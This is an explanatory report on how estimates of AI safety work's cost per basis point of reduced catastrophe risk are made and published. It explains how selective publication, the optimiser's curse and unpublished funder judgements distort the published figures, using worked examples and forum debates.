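# Which AI risk-reduction estimates get written, published and circulated

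## What an AI risk-reduction estimate is and how one reaches the public

An AI risk-reduction estimate is a number for how much a piece of work lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, often stated per dollar. The work may be a research project, a training programme, an organisation, or the whole field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. In this literature, "catastrophe" mostly means an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a loss about as bad and as permanent. Donors use the estimates to choose between grants, and students to choose between careers.

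People make more of these estimates than they publish. If the decision to publish has nothing to do with the numbers, readers just have less information. But when the two are related, averaging the published estimates will give the wrong answer, even if each one was made carefully.

### A calculation with one soft input

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, and a research programme costing $20 million would remove one thousandth of that risk. The probability falls from 10% to 9.99%. A fall of one hundredth of a percentage point is one basis point, so the programme's cost per basis point is $20 million. In general:

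cost per basis point = cost ÷ (10,000 × baseline risk × share of the risk removed)

A lower figure is more favourable to the work.

The cost comes from a budget. The baseline risk is a forecast, and many people have made one. The share of that risk the programme would remove is usually a guess by whoever makes the estimate. Changing that guess from one ten-thousandth to one hundredth lowers the programme's estimated cost per basis point from $200 million to $2 million, with no change to its staff or budget. A donor who pays up to $50 million per basis point would fund it only under the second guess.

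"Removed" should refer to counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the work and what would have happened without it. If someone equally good would have done the same research anyway, the programme removed no risk. And "a 10% reduction" from a baseline of 20% can mean a fall to 18% (a tenth of the risk) or a fall five times as large, to 10% (ten percentage points).

### Direct estimates

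Some authors estimate the effect on risk directly. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) is a good example because it lists its inputs one by one. Hazem, a first-year university student, wanted to know whether to go into safety research or to start companies and give the money away. Hazem assumed a 0.75% default chance of catastrophe and that each doubling of cumulative research effort would cut the risk by 5%. A new graduate would contribute about 1.7 quality-adjusted years of research before advanced AI arrived, out of a field total of roughly 15,000, and 30% of that contribution would not have happened otherwise. After a further allowance for future generations, Hazem estimated that a career in safety research would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly evaluates global health charities.

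The 5% came from a comment on an internet forum, and the 30% was a judgement call. Hazem was open about both, and wrote that whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on the assumption about doublings. (It can't depend on that alone. With a baseline of 0.75%, there aren't 3 percentage points to remove.)

The spread can be much wider. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a sketch written in a couple of hours, has a low case in which the field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and a middle case in which it has a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. A researcher saves one life per year of work in the low case and one per five minutes of work in the middle case. These results differ by a factor of about 25,000. The guess about risk reduction accounts for a factor of 250, and the rest comes from assumptions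 about how many researchers there are, how long they work and how many years of human life are at stake.

An estimate depends on the form of the model as well as its inputs. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures risk reduction in "microdooms", a unit of one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. It starts from a field of 350 people. If risk falls linearly by ten percentage points as the field grows to 10,000, one more person averts 10 microdooms. If returns diminish, and a field of 100,000 would remove twenty points, the next person averts 49. If the existing 350 people have already removed ten points, their mean contribution is 286, which is the assumed ten points divided by 350. This figure is an average over people already in the field, while the other two are for a newcomer, and a careless reader could easily confuse the two kinds of figure.

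More formal work has the same weakness. In the simplest version of the model in economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three things: the percentage fall in risk from spending one percent more, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. The 180 has a sound basis, since US agencies value a life at around $10 million and Americans consume about $56,000 each per year. Jones's only support for the 0.01 is that it seems plausible.

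The fuller model replaces that elasticity with the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate, which is more intuitive. Jones sets this fraction at one half, which makes the optimal spending 15.8% of GDP a year. If spending were five times less effective, the optimal amount would be zero. Because so little is known about this input, Jones drew it uniformly from 0 to 0.99 and drew the other uncertain inputs at random too. Across ten million runs, the optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them. These results still support large spending fairly well, but the effectiveness of that spending remains unmeasured.

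Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that built a model for comparing causes, reported the same thing in general terms: extreme values of a few deeply uncertain parameters mostly determine the long-run value of work on existential risk. One of those parameters is the sign of the effect, since safety work might make things worse, for instance by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Hazem's calculation does not include this possibility. A commenter on Hazem's post noted that the default settings of the Rethink Priorities model give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of a good outcome if it has any.

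### Proxy units and surveys

Other authors stop short of the risk and count something nearer to hand: research years, career changes, papers, minutes of video watched. These are proxy units. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute", which is

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of the message × alignment of the message

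and divided it by cost. Views are on record. The last three factors are ratings, and the one for audience quality would normally lie anywhere between 0.1 and 100. On this measure good AI safety channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

A proxy is easier to check than a probability of extinction. Michaël Trazzi, who runs one of the channels, replied that the viewing figures for the channel's short videos were too low by an order of magnitude and that the cost was $8,000 rather than $24,000. With both changes, the channel's score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch and Austin had counted weeks of unpaid work as a cost, and Abramovitch defended that choice in the comments. Trazzi's viewing figures with the original cost would give a score of about 130. The dispute was therefore partly over data and partly over what to count, and readers could see and judge both parts.

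A proxy such as viewer-minutes can't show how much risk a minute of viewing removes. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objected that viewer-minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. The lack of a risk figure is also a problem whenever a donor has to choose between a video channel and a research fellowship. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, recommends intermediate units as feasible, but concedes that comparing one unit with another requires either a judgement of relative value or a direct estimate of risk.

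A survey organiser asks a group of people how likely a catastrophe is, or which kinds of work deserve more money, and reports the median or mean without building a model. Direct estimates then use the results as their baseline risk. Hazem had several to choose from: 0.38% from forecasters with strong records, 3% from specialists in the same tournament, and a median of 5% from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Using the highest instead of the lowest makes any given project look about thirteen times cheaper per basis point. Who answered a survey can therefore greatly affect a direct estimate, even if the estimate doesn't mention the respondents.

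### From a question to a number that people repeat

Someone first has to decide that the estimate is worth making, then finish it, write it up and publish it. After that, other people have to find it and cite it. The process can stop at any of these steps.

Many estimates are never started. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether any public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities existed. The researcher Michael Dickens replied first, saying that someone could make such estimates but nobody had. He corrected his answer after others pointed to models that Sempere had built in 2021. Dickens follows the subject closely and wants more such work, so his mistake suggests that circulation, the last step, can fail even when an estimate has been public for years, leaving informed people unaware of it.

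Some finished estimates stay private. NunoSempere mentions a document in which Thomas Kwa estimated the value of "everything" in effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. People with access have discussed the document at length in its comments, but it is closed to the public. SoGive, a charity evaluator, commissioned NunoSempere's own thresholds. A version went online elsewhere, but they reached the movement's main forum only in July 2026, a few years after the work was done. NunoSempere adds in the post that such work would no longer seem worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave.

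The people making an estimate and the people it describes can also disagree about publication. Trazzi told Abramovitch and Austin that their first draft missed important data and suggested waiting, but they went ahead with publication. If they had waited, the ranking might have been more accurate, or it might not have appeared.

In a survey, the organiser draws up a list of people to invite, and some of them answer. Some surveys also need respondents' consent to make their answers public. The published median therefore excludes people who were never invited, people who did not answer and people who withheld consent, though the reasons for their absence may be quite different.

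### A wrong estimate and a misleading set of estimates

One of two easily confused faults occurs within a single estimate. Cochrane, the organisation whose handbook guides reviews of medical evidence, describes this fault in clinical studies as the risk that a result will overestimate or underestimate the true effect of a treatment.

Hazem's post, for example, attributed the 0.75% chance of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a well-regarded group of forecasters. In May 2026, about six weeks after publication, a member of the group pointed out that it had forecast 25%. Hazem did not know where the lower figure had come from, but suspected that a number found with the help of an AI model had gone unchecked, and warned readers that other numbers were probably wrong too. The error made safety work look less valuable. If the result scales with the baseline risk, as Hazem says it does, Samotsvety's actual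 figure would have made the career look about thirty times better.

The other fault, which the rest of this report covers, lies in which estimates the public sees. If ten careful people assess the same programme and only those with favourable answers publish, the average of the published figures may be too favourable even if each one is sound.

Finding an error in a published estimate takes different information from finding a bias in which estimates get published. A reader found the Samotsvety error by comparing the post with the original forecast. Reading posts would not have revealed an estimate that its author decided not to post. Better arithmetic doesn't remove the bias either, since a selection of correctly calculated estimates can mislead as badly as a selection of careless ones. Detecting the bias requires knowing something about the missing estimates, or at least why they are missing.

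### Why AI safety is exposed

In medicine, a large trial sometimes shows that the small published ones were too optimistic. AI safety has no equivalent because, as NunoSempere points out, nobody can run several copies of the world and try a different strategy in each. The nearest substitutes measure proxies. For example, a study could compare applicants who just made it into a research fellowship with those who just missed, and see who went on to do more research. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how much risk the research removes. A skewed set of published estimates can therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

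The inputs are largely judgement. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* assumes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. A footnote explains that 2% seemed a reasonable upper end because the true figure is "definitely lower than 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%". The resulting cost per basis point runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The guess is hard to improve on, and the paper rightly states it openly. If every competent estimate fell between $20 million and $25 million per basis point, hiding half of them would do little harm, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred, so it matters a great deal which ones are published.

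The field is also small. Hazem estimates that it has about 1,100 people in 113 organisations. A donor who looks up an AI safety organisation may find one public estimate or none, so a single missing estimate can change the donor's whole impression. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, the second author of the YouTube ranking, replied to Trazzi that impressions spread by word of mouth in such a tight-knit field, and that publishing criticism of people in it takes a thick skin. He added that Manifund would probably publish some rough results soon. The YouTube ranking came out five days later and included Trazzi's channel.

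## How selective publication changes what the published numbers say

A donor who finds the only public estimate for a programme, or averages the three or four that exist, treats them as a fair sample of the estimates people have finished. How far wrong this goes depends on the publication probability, which is the chance that a finished estimate becomes public. Call the estimate x and this chance s(x), since it may vary with what the estimate says. Then:

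mean of published estimates − mean of all finished estimates = Cov(x, s) ÷ average of s

The covariance, Cov(x, s), is positive if larger estimates tend to have a better chance of publication, and negative if they tend to have a worse one. The published mean weights each estimate x by its chance of publication, s(x), so it equals the average of x × s(x) divided by the average of s(x). Subtracting the average of x leaves the covariance divided by the average of s(x).

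Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, a guide for survey researchers, also give a version that is easier to apply. For estimates it reads:

published mean − mean of all = share withheld × (published mean − withheld mean)

By this formula, authors who publish one randomly chosen estimate out of twenty bias the average less than authors who publish nineteen and withhold the one they dislike. But Flygare and Hedlin point out in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* that the covariance is hard to estimate without the missing values.

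"Published" has to be taken broadly here. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, lists fourteen steps from carrying out a study to including its data in a review, and the study's result can affect what people do at any of them. One step is the reviewer finding the paper. By that standard, Sempere's 2021 models were online but still missing for anyone who, like Dickens, didn't think of them. Scargle also agrees with a referee that the bias applies to a single published study, since the same filter determines which study appears.

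### A worked example

Suppose many people have each estimated how many basis points of risk an AI safety programme would remove with $100 million, and the base-10 logarithms of their estimates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The median estimate is then 1 basis point, and about two thirds of the estimates lie between 0.1 and 10. The mean is 14, because a few very large estimates pull it up. This spread is wide, but NunoSempere's range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 if it covered 90% of reasonable estimates.

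Now suppose authors publish every estimate above the median and one in five of those below it. Of every 100 finished estimates, readers see the 50 highest and 10 of the others. The median of those 60 is about the 30th highest, or around 3.3 basis points, compared with 1 basis point for all 100.

The mean rises from 14 to 23, a smaller proportional change. The lower 50 estimates add up to only about 1% of the total, so withholding 40 of them barely reduces the total but cuts the number of estimates by two fifths. The covariance formula gives the increase as 5.5 divided by 0.6, or about 9.

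The same reasoning limits how far selective publication can raise the mean. If every estimate is positive, withholding some can't increase the total, so the published mean is at most the mean of all the estimates divided by the share published. With 60% published, it can be at most 1.67 times the mean of all the estimates, and in the example it is 1.65 times.

| Chance of publishing a below-median estimate | Share of all estimates published | Published median (bp) | Published mean (bp) |
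|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 14 |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 2.1 | 19 |
| 1 in 5 | 60% | 3.3 | 23 |
| none | 50% | 4.7 | 28 |

Whether selective publication changes the median more than the mean depends on the unit. If researchers report cost per basis point instead, the withheld estimates are the large numbers. Withholding them lowers the median from $100 million to $30 million and the mean by almost as large a proportion, from about $1.4 billion to about $490 million.

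The means in the table are also averages over a very large number of estimates. About half of the original mean of 14 basis points comes from the top 1% of estimates. A reader with ten published estimates will usually have none of these, and will probably calculate a mean well below 23 basis points. With so few estimates, the median is safer to use, even though the filter distorts it more.

If someone could count the finished estimates, even without reading them, that would be enough to calculate a limit on how far selective publication could distort the published numbers. Copas and Jackson worked out a limit of this kind for medical reviews in 2004, and *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) builds on it for studies of diagnostic tests. In the example, the worst filter that lets 60% of estimates through would publish the top 60%. The published estimates would then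 have a median of 3.3 and a mean of 23.5, so the filter already described is about as bad as a 60% filter can be. If only one estimate in ten were public, the worst case would be a median of 44 and a mean of 120.

Collecting more published estimates does not help. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, uses an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that splits the error of an average into three factors:

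error = correlation between the value and being observed × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of the values

Here f is the share observed. Chooi applied this to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The correlation between voting for Donald Trump and being in the sample was only about −0.004, but the sample was such a small part of the electorate that the middle factor was large (about 52 in Texas). As a result, the 4,222 Texans in the survey were no more informative about Trump's share of the vote than a random sample of 19. In the worked example the middle factor is only 0.8, but the standard deviation is about 200 basis points, so a correlation below 0.06 is enough to produce the whole error in the mean. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by looking at which estimates had been published.

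Other fields give some idea of how large the distortion can be. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It estimated that selective publication had inflated the average effect by a factor of 1.39 in psychology, 1.62 in medicine, 1.78 in environmental science and 2.16 in economics. These estimates rest on patterns in the published results, which can have other causes. Selection also isn't always strong. *Characterizing the File Drawer* (Bergman and Chowanajin, 2026) traced unwritten trials of programmes for parents and found that researchers still wrote up statistically insignificant test-score results at high rates. None of these inflation factors applies directly to AI safety, where estimates vary far more and don't have to pass a significance threshold.

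### When some of the work raises risk

The ceiling on the mean no longer applies if some of the values are negative, because withholding a negative estimate makes the total larger. A value is negative if the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose one programme in three backfires, and the harms are spread over the same range of sizes as the benefits. The mean of all the estimates is then 4.7 basis points per $100 million. If authors publish every favourable estimate and no unfavourable one, the published mean is 14, three times as high, even though two thirds of the estimates are public. If all the estimates were positive, publishing two thirds of them could raise the mean by at most half. If half the programmes backfire, the mean of all the estimates is zero and the published mean is still 14.

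Readers would see nothing odd in such a record, because every published estimate would be a plausible positive number. Using cost per basis point makes the gap even harder to see, because the unit has no sensible value for work that adds risk. An author who finds harm can't report it as a high cost and would have to change units or say that the calculation didn't work out.

In Scargle's main example, a thousand studies look for an effect that doesn't exist, and only the top 5% of results get published. The 50 published results average 2.06 standard deviations above zero, and a reviewer who combined them would calculate a probability of about 1 in 10^48 of getting them by chance.

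That filter blocks every result below its threshold. If one in five of the weaker results were also published, the published average would be 0.34. (Scargle's formula for such leaky filters gives about 1.65, but it divides by the number of strong results alone and leaves out the weak ones that were also published.) So usually withholding unfavourable results distorts the published average much less than always withholding them, at least when they are the majority.

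### The optimiser's curse

So far, this section has compared published estimates with all finished estimates. But the finished estimates can be wrong too, and choosing among them by size makes the chosen one likely to be wrong in a particular direction.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high. If three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

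The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction covers three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. An estimate can therefore be too high even when the best option is chosen.

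Biases that differ between estimators make matters worse. If some are habitually optimistic, the top estimate is likely to come from one of them, so the choice selects for bias as well as for luck, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes in discussing auctions. (In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.)

Selective publication is closely related to the optimiser's curse. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, showed that whenever people choose an option because its estimate passed a positive threshold, that estimate is too high on average, even if they never rank the options. An author who publishes only favourable results applies such a threshold, and a donor who then funds the best-looking programme adds a further upward bias through the optimiser's curse.

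In the worked example, a donor takes the highest of ten published estimates. Those ten are what remains of about seventeen, and the missing seven were all below the median, so the donor has in effect taken the highest of seventeen. If the estimates are for different programmes, the highest of ten is typically about 35 basis points per $100 million, and the highest of seventeen is about 62. If half of the variance in the logarithms of the estimates reflects real differences between programmes and half is error, the programme estimated at 62 would typically achieve about 8 basis points per $100 million.

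titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the curse to the baseline risks that these calculations start from. In titotal's simulation a researcher assesses 100 threats to humanity, most of them very unlikely to cause extinction, with errors that are typically a factor of 100 in either direction. The median overestimate for the top threat was a factor of 60,000. With ten threats it was about 1,000. When half the threats had errors of only about a factor of ten, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although the well-understood one was really four times as dangerous.

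The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size shouldn't be applied to a real estimate because it depends mostly on the assumed errors and the assumed distribution of true risks. titotal describes that distribution as the most likely weak point, and nobody can check it. People also came to worry about AI through arguments, not by assigning numbers to a hundred threats and keeping the highest, and those arguments deserve some weight.

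Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, made before looking at the estimate. In the simplest version the estimate keeps a weight of

true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

and the prior gets the rest. With equal variances, the weight is one half, which is how 62 became 8 on the logarithmic scale with a prior of 1. GiveWell does something similar when it cuts its estimate for deworming by a factor of about eight because the evidence rests largely on one trial. titotal looked for a similar discount among people who estimate existential risks and found none. The right correction also depends on what it is for, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues for experiments. A donor choosing between two programmes mainly needs the right one to come top, while a donor deciding whether to give at all needs to know how large its effect is.

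### Why the usual tests have little to work on

Medical reviewers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result. Large, precise studies cluster at the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so if no studies are missing, the plot should look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results were not published, one bottom corner is empty.

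*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and says the minimum may be much higher when the studies differ substantially. The test also requires the studies' standard errors to vary. *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* found by simulation that with ten or fewer studies, even the greatest possible asymmetry on one of its measures was not enough to rule out chance.

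AI safety estimates fall further short of these conditions than a small medical literature does. Few programmes have two public estimates, let alone ten, and estimates for different programmes measure different things. The estimates also lack standard errors in the required sense. Some authors give a range, but it describes their own uncertainty and may be narrow only because they were overconfident. In medicine, a small trial is both noisier and easier to abandon quietly, which leaves a corner of the funnel plot empty. Estimates of AI risk reduction have no sample size, though a rough one takes an evening and a careful one takes months.

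Even a good funnel plot would not show conclusively whether publication was selective. Sterne and colleagues point out that asymmetry can arise because small studies are of poorer quality or treated sicker patients, and that a plot can look symmetrical despite selective publication.

Another common check is to calculate how many unpublished null results would cancel the published finding. If the number is large, the finding is considered safe. Scargle showed that this is a mistake because the calculation assumes that the missing results average zero, when the filter has made them lower than average. In the example with a thousand studies, the calculation gives a figure of 78 unpublished results for each published one, but the 19 that exist for each already account for the whole effect.

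Pollsters can also use a past election to adjust for who ends up in their sample. Chooi took the 2016 relation between voting and being in the sample, used it to correct the 2024 state polls, and cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 percentage points to 5. This was possible because the 2016 votes had been counted, but no comparable count exists for the risk that a research programme removed.

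### When the published numbers are too low

Selective publication can also make safety work look worse than it would if every estimate were published. The published mean is too low whenever the withheld estimates are higher on average than the published ones, and a few very large withheld estimates are enough to cause this.

Analysts may withhold some estimates because they look absurd. An analyst whose spreadsheet gives $200,000 per basis point will look for a mistake and, on finding none, may still keep the figure private for fear of seeming careless. The evidence for this is thin. titotal supposes, in passing, that an organisation might be unwilling to state probabilities below 1 in 1,000 or above 1 in 10. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) allows for a milder effect in ordinary science, giving an illustration in which even the strongest results have only a 90% chance of publication.

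The effect could still be large. In the worked example, suppose authors withhold only the estimates above 100 basis points per $100 million, which are the top 2.3%. The mean falls from 14 to 5.5, while the median barely moves. If they also withhold four in five of the estimates below the median, the published median is 3.1, three times the median of all the estimates, while the published mean is 9, about a third too low.

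Withholding absurd figures may bring the published mean closer to the truth, because the optimiser's curse makes the highest estimates the most suspect. If half of the variance is error, as assumed earlier, the programmes' true mean is 3.8 basis points. The mean estimate is 14 basis points with the top estimates and 5.5 without them.

Secrecy can keep an estimate from being published whether or not it is sound. Justifying an estimate for a private negotiation with a government, or for work on an undisclosed security flaw, may require revealing the plan. If the most effective work is also the most sensitive, its estimates will be missing, and the published record will understate what safety work can achieve.

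## Estimates that are never made or never published

The formulas for selective publication start from a set of finished estimates, some of which people publish. In AI safety that set is small, because nobody has made most of the estimates a donor might want. An estimate that was never made has no result for anyone to like or dislike, so its absence usually leaves readers with less information without biasing the average of the rest. The exception is when someone avoids making an estimate because they can guess the result.

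### Why so few people make them

When Trazzi asked about an AI safety GiveWell in September 2025, he wanted figures such as a 0.01% to 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 for $10 million given to some organisation. If those are percentage points, the cost is between $1 million and $10 million per basis point. Several people who fund or follow the field then explained why nobody supplies such figures.

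Dickens thought that anyone making such an estimate would have to invent the most uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the result. He still considered the exercise underrated and offered to do it on commission. He pointed to a rough model he had just built comparing AnimalHarmBench, a test of AI models' regard for animals, with ordinary animal advocacy. About two hours later, a reader replied that the test had cost roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. The cost was one of the few inputs that anyone could look up, and the reader could correct it because the model was public.

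Invented inputs make estimates poor, but they don't prevent people from making them. Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, had put much the same question to the forum two years earlier ("longtermist" projects are those meant to improve the far future, mostly by preventing existential catastrophes). Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly backs AI safety work, produced two estimates in a single comment. He gave a campaign for rules on large AI training runs a 4% chance of success, assumed that success would lower the risk by one percentage point, and arrived at 400 microdooms, or 4 basis points. For a year of research by an average participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he assumed that 3,000 person-years of work had so far solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving all of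 it was half of what humanity needed:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

Larsen called both estimates terrible. He noted that a botched law might have an effect of −5% instead of +1%, which would make the campaign worth −2,000 microdooms. But he thought ten hours of work on each estimate would considerably narrow the uncertainty. Another commenter, CEvans, was happy for grantmakers to make such estimates for themselves but expected the final figure to mislead donors who knew the field less well. That is an argument for keeping both high and low estimates private.

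Claire Zabel worked at GiveWell before working on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. She thought the estimates would go out of date too quickly. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value at an election. GiveWell can rely on slower evidence. Zabel said that one study it uses took eight years from start to publication, and that most of the AI safety field is younger than that.

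Zabel also doubted that enough small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates to justify the work. This was a fair point in 2025, but it may be getting weaker. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, expected a lot of new money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees as they became able to sell their shares, and gave this as a reason to widen the pool of projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announces a public database of AI safety projects, predicts billions of dollars and is looking for donors with between $100,000 and $10 million or more to give. Both forecasts come from people with an interest in attracting donors. The database's builders want new donors to use it, and Mowshowitz asks for donations to his own organisation, Balsa Research, in the same post.

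The safety researcher Neel Nanda thought any estimate was doomed if it ignored how much people disagree about fundamentals. He could imagine conditional estimates, of the form "if you accept this worldview, an extra million dollars does this much". *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* had run into the same difficulty in May 2025, after setting out to compare donations to more than 50 organisations. The best choice depended on whether a donor believed in "guarding", which means checking whether a model is safe to release, or in "robustness", which means techniques for making models safe. A donor who thinks good checks will force AI companies to develop the techniques themselves has less reason to pay for the techniques. About 20 hours of work produced a typology and a list of 13 nonprofits that work on making superintelligent systems safe. Six were seeking donations, but it remained unclear how to rank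 them.

Evaluating organisations also takes a lot of work. Larks, a forum user, reviewed AI safety organisations every year until 2021 without giving impact figures. He wrote in Eevee's thread that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Some donors did say they had used the reviews, occasionally years later. Joel Becker had taken early steps towards an evaluator and found funders uninterested, although Larsen wrote in the same thread that he would love to fund one if someone could do it well.

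All of these obstacles would prevent favourable and unfavourable estimates about equally often. Austin Chen offered a different explanation, that Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, have little to gain from publishing their analyses. Their funding doesn't depend on it, and publication exposes them to criticism and other trouble. Chen did not say which analyses are riskiest to publish, but his remark that criticising people in a tight-knit field takes a thick skin suggests that unfavourable ones are. Ozzie Gooen had similarly observed in 2023 that people in the field are mostly on friendly terms and that candid evaluation is scarce.

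Chen and Gooen know the field well, but they were guessing at motives, and neither named an estimate that someone had suppressed. In April 2026 Chen said that his own organisation, Manifund, had published its study of YouTube channels and had nothing similar in preparation.

### How far Sempere got in 2021

Dickens knew of only one person who had made a real effort, Nuño Sempere. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) looked at twelve organisations to see whether quantitative evaluation would be useful in this area. He had hoped for results like GiveWell's, but with far wider ranges. If organisation A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of good, and organisation B produces between 0.01 and 1,000 with the same resources, the ranges overlap, but a donor should still prefer A.

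He did not reach that point. To rank the organisations, he would have had to quantify every remaining uncertainty about each one and convert the results to a common unit. He considered quality-adjusted research projects, the "microtopia" (a millionth of the value of an ideal future) and a comparison with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on longtermist work. Each had problems. For instance, a research project in one area may do far more good than a project of equal quality in another.

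Sempere did produce some numbers. For the internet forum LessWrong, he treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time, so the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 came to about 17 researcher-years, from a staff of around six. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Its own model gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good at ALLFED than in AI safety. With Sempere's inputs, the figure was about 50%. Neither percentage can be compared with the LessWrong estimate, which is in researcher-years.

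Sempere's progress depended on what the organisations had already released. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours had published a detailed self-evaluation that he could start from. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had no recent annual review, so he relied on its reputation and was dissatisfied with the result. ALLFED did not answer his questions about its staff numbers and budget. An organisation that publishes little about itself can therefore prevent outsiders from estimating its effect, even unintentionally.

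Sempere also listed fourteen organisations he had left out and gave his reasons, which very few evaluators do. He excluded six that support or fund other organisations to keep the work manageable. He left out the Qualia Research Institute because its route to impact seemed implausible, and the Center for Election Science partly because its route was too clear to need the exercise. He had a view of both before evaluating them, so an average of the published evaluations would omit one organisation he expected to do badly and one with unusually solid prospects.

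### Judgements that people make and keep private

Longview is the best-documented case of unpublished estimates. In reply to Trazzi, a member of its staff wrote that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. The reply gives no information about what those estimates contain.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income and recommends funds to them, saw some of Longview's earlier private documents when it reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, found that in almost every case where its internal reasoning was visible, Longview had considered possible downsides or the case against the grant. Townsend compared this reasoning with the fund's public reports, which left that material out. He had little incentive to invent the omission, since it was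 largely the fault of his own employer, Giving What We Can, which had written the public reports.

The missing material was mostly argument, however. In 2023 Longview had no clear metric for how much good a grant did and no fixed bar for funding. It ranked its options roughly and informally, then funded the best. Longview persuaded Townsend that this might be sensible for a funder making few grants, because maintaining a metric takes time that could go into finding better grants. Townsend's comparison is therefore strong evidence that donors were reading a one-sided case, but only weak evidence that Longview had many unpublished estimates. He also saw just one grant that Longview had examined thoroughly and then not funded, so he learned little about the rejections despite his access.

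The Long-Term Future Fund is more likely to have numbers for the applications it rejects, since Townsend mentions that it does use a metric and a bar. But it seldom explains its rejections in public. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), written from inside the fund, gives the reasons. Some assessments contain confidential information, writing them up takes time, and a fund that publicly criticises individual applicants looks like a bully. Applicants might also stay away for fear of bad publicity, and other funders might copy a public rejection without forming their own view.

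These are decent reasons, and none is a wish to make AI safety look good. But Linch also wrote that the main reason for rejecting a project is that the expected results don't justify the cost, so not explaining rejections mostly means not publishing low estimates. The covariance between an estimate and its chance of publication is the same whether people withhold low estimates out of kindness or self-interest.

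Linch's disguised examples show what the public doesn't see. One academic proposed a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was common. Other applicants had produced mediocre work with an earlier grant, which Linch thought might be the most common reason for rejection on the list. Other funders later backed many of the rejected projects. Several donors said they had funded a project because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would have done so, but in several of those cases the fund had already rejected it.

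A private judgement can also be wrong. Linch had worried about one applicant's history, but another funder paid before Linch could finish checking, and none of the worries came true. Publishing these doubts might have damaged a sound project. The Long-Term Future Fund later tried a compromise: in early 2024 it published a list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, with the details fictionalised to hide the applicants' identities. Donors can learn from the list roughly how good a project must be to get funded, but not which real projects were rejected.

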